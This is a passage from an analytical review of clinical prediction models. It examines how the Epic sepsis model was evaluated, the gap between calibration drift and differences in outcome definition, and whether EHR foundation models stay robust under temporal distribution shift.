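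*EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (Guo, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) cites the Epic sepsis model as an example of change over time, because Epic developed the model on data from 2013 to 2015 and the Michigan data date from 2018 and 2019. But the two evaluations also defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers criticised Epic's definition for relying on billing codes alone but said the analysis itself was not wrong.

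A difference in how an outcome is defined can look like drift. If billing codes identified sepsis in 10% of stays and a clinical definition identified it in 7%, a model calibrated to the codes would overpredict clinically defined sepsis by 3 percentage points from its first day of use. To measure drift, researchers would need to test the model repeatedly at the same hospital using the same definition. The Michigan study provides evidence that a widely used model can be badly calibrated at a particular hospital, but weaker evidence that the model had once been well calibrated there.

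Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across validations of the first version. Epic has since released a second version, which had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four US health systems, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher AUC does not show that the new version's probabilities are right. The new version also still produced many false alerts, and the study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

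### Pretrained models of health records

Each model in the veterans' studies learned one task. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues tested whether models pretrained on health records keep their performance longer. They treated each patient's history as a sequence of days, each with codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests, and trained networks to predict the next day's codes. The largest pretraining set had 1.8 million patients and 382 million coded events from Stanford's hospitals.

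The researchers then froze each network and used its features in logistic regressions for four outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days and transfer to intensive care. The comparison models were logistic regressions on simple features that recorded which codes and abnormal test results each patient had. They trained the task models on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021.

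On tasks where ranking got worse over time, AUC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years with features from a pretrained Transformer and by 7% with simple features. The researchers also measured calibration error, but in the abstract they claim an advantage only for ranking.

That advantage is weak evidence about calibration, because a pretrained model could rank later patients better than a simple regression and still overpredict just as much if the event became rarer for everyone. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* describes pretrained health-record models as more robust over time, but that description doesn't separate ranking from calibration.

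The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the pretrained models differed from the simple regressions in size and in how they represented a patient's history, as well as in pretraining. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues also trained networks with the same architecture directly on the tasks, and comparing the calibration of those networks with that of the pretrained models would come closer to isolating the effect.

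In their test of scale, the Transformer's performance and robustness improved as the pretraining set grew from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients. But the smallest set ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, just before the test years of 2020 and 2021, so more recent data could account for some of the gain. The largest network had 42 million parameters, fewer than half as many as BERT-base and far fewer than current language models.

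The choice also depends on how easily each kind of model can be updated. Fully retraining the Perth model takes about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, so the hospital could easily do it every month. Pretraining a large network again takes far more computation, but a hospital could keep the network fixed and refit only the logistic regression on top. A fair trial would update both kinds of model with the same new labels on the same schedule and track their calibration at the same hospital. Testing both without updates would miss the possibility that a small model with fresh labels may stay better calibrated than a large one that nobody updates.
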